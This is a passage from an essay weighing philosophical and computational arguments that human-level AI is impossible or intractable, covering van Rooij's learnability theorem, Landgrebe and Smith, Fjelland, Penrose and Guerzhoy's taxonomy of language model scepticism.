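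Van Rooij and Guest have since written that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. This restates the theorem but still does not connect it to human behaviour.

The low standard also makes everyday evidence relevant to the theorem. Language models learn from what people have written, and they predict the next word far better than random guessing. GPT-4.5 beat every human participant at predicting ratings of social norms. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems seem human-like only in undemanding tests and go wrong in "exponentially many situations". These successes do not strictly contradict the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows, not whether a learner can succeed at any given size. But van Rooij and colleagues also assert that existing systems fail to meet their standard, which is hard to believe when that standard is barely above chance.

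The theorem is still a reason not to claim that AGI is inevitable. A search is certain to succeed in practice only if its method is known to finish in a realistic time, and nobody has proved that any method of building AGI does. Guerzhoy agrees, and doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. The question is open, and evidence about how quickly real systems improve is more relevant to it than this theorem.

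### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, a German AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, that AGI would need an adequate model of the human mind, and that no such model is possible because the mind is a complex system, like an economy or a living cell. In their account, the parts of such a system change as they interact, new kinds of behaviour keep appearing, and its surroundings affect it in ways that no fixed set of equations captures, so data from its past are a poor sample of its future.

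Even if most of this is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument assumes that a machine must model the human mind to match it. AGI requires only that a machine do the same work, and it may do so by different means, as chess programs do. The machine also doesn't need to predict what any particular person would say next, just as a new employee can replace an old one without predicting every decision the old one would have made.

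Landgrebe and Smith made a more testable claim in a 2019 paper, that no computer could master human dialogue well enough to pass Turing's test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, and then say which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a human character. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly ask for a much longer conversation, but the result is some evidence against the argument that human dialogue is too varied to model mathematically.

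Their point about change is stronger. A model trained on last year's data may handle new circumstances badly, and GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories suggests that this weakness is real. But people cope with the same changes by continuing to learn. Unless machines can never do that, the argument shows only that matching human intelligence is hard.

### Bodies and societies

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland reaches a similar conclusion in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He revives Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers could not acquire intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. In Fjelland's phrase, they "are not in the world". Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that we can use it but not put it into words. For example, a child learns to ride a bicycle by riding one and learns when to keep quiet by living among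 people.

The argument depends on the premise that such knowledge comes only from living a human sort of life. This premise has become less plausible since Dreyfus wrote, because neural networks can learn tacit skills from examples. The result on social norms suggests that a model can even learn a good deal about living among people from what they write.

Fjelland may well be right that text is not enough, since robots still seem to need data from robots, as the experiments with π0.5 showed. But that is a reason to give machines bodies and let them act among people, which companies are already doing. His argument would show that this must fail only if a machine could never be "in the world" in the relevant sense. Requiring a human childhood for this would make the claim true by definition, without showing what a robot could learn to do. A robot might not even need a childhood of its own,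 since engineers can copy what one robot has learned into the others.

### What brains show

The existence of human intelligence is evidence against all these arguments. Brains are physical, and evolution produced them without anyone designing or understanding them. If they contain nothing supernatural, no law of nature prevents matter from being generally intelligent.

The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that brains are physical but thinks they do something no ordinary digital computer can. He relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks mathematicians can still see that such statements are true. The usual reply is that they can do so only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people know this about the rules behind their own reasoning. Van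 Rooij and colleagues avoid this dispute by granting that thought is computation.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that the existence of brains counts against claims that matching human intelligence is computationally intractable. These claims assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that the hardest problems in NP have no fast solution. But a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language. If producing them is intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened.

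That choice leaves out a third possibility, which his own reply to van Rooij suggests. A problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the one case that matters. Evolution could then have produced human brains without extraordinary luck, even if P ≠ NP. The size of the genome also supports this possibility. The number of possible sequences of three billion DNA letters has about 1.8 billion digits, and evolution can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. It succeeded without searching them all because small changes often brought small improvements.

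The possibility that intelligence arose by luck is harder to dismiss than Guerzhoy allows, though. Intelligent beings would find themselves on a planet where intelligence arose even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion, so our existence tells us little about how easily it arises.

Even if intelligence arises easily, the existence of brains doesn't show that people can build an equivalent. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and countless living animals to work with. Language models learn from recorded examples of human behaviour. Evolution didn't work that way, so its success is no evidence that this method will. Evolution's success also doesn't show how soon people could build an equivalent. The sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy, but after some seventy years of research nobody runs a commercial fusion power station.

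### What "if ever" requires

These arguments support claims of very different strength. The strongest is that no amount of time, money or ingenuity could produce a machine that matches people. Landgrebe, Smith, Penrose and Fjelland claim this about computers. A weaker one is that such a machine is possible in principle but intractable to build by a particular method, as van Rooij and colleagues claim about learning from human behaviour. Other methods might still work, such as copying the structure of the brain or letting a machine practise on tasks that a computer can mark. The weakest claim is that the problem is unsolved, and we know of neither a barrier nor a solution.

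Guerzhoy sorted the arguments of language model sceptics and found that many are about learning, though they often sound like claims of impossibility. In these arguments, a model could in principle have the necessary abilities but could not learn them from a feasible amount of data. He reads LeCun's argument this way, since a large enough network could represent how the world works but might not be able to learn this from text alone. More data, other kinds of data or a better learning method could remove such an obstacle.

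Kersting's words imply only that the problem is unsolved, because one can decline to promise success without knowing of any barrier. He could hardly adopt the stronger claims. In his 2018 paper, he treats computation as sufficient for understanding how to achieve intelligent behaviour in machines, which conflicts with Landgrebe and Smith. The theorem covers every fast method that works from examples, including those with built-in rules, so if it applied to human behaviour, it would also count against his own cluster's combination of learning and reasoning.

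The modest reading is easy to defend, but on that reading Kersting differs little from people who expect AGI. Even the median expert on the FRI panel, who thought AGI was likely this century, did not rule out failure.
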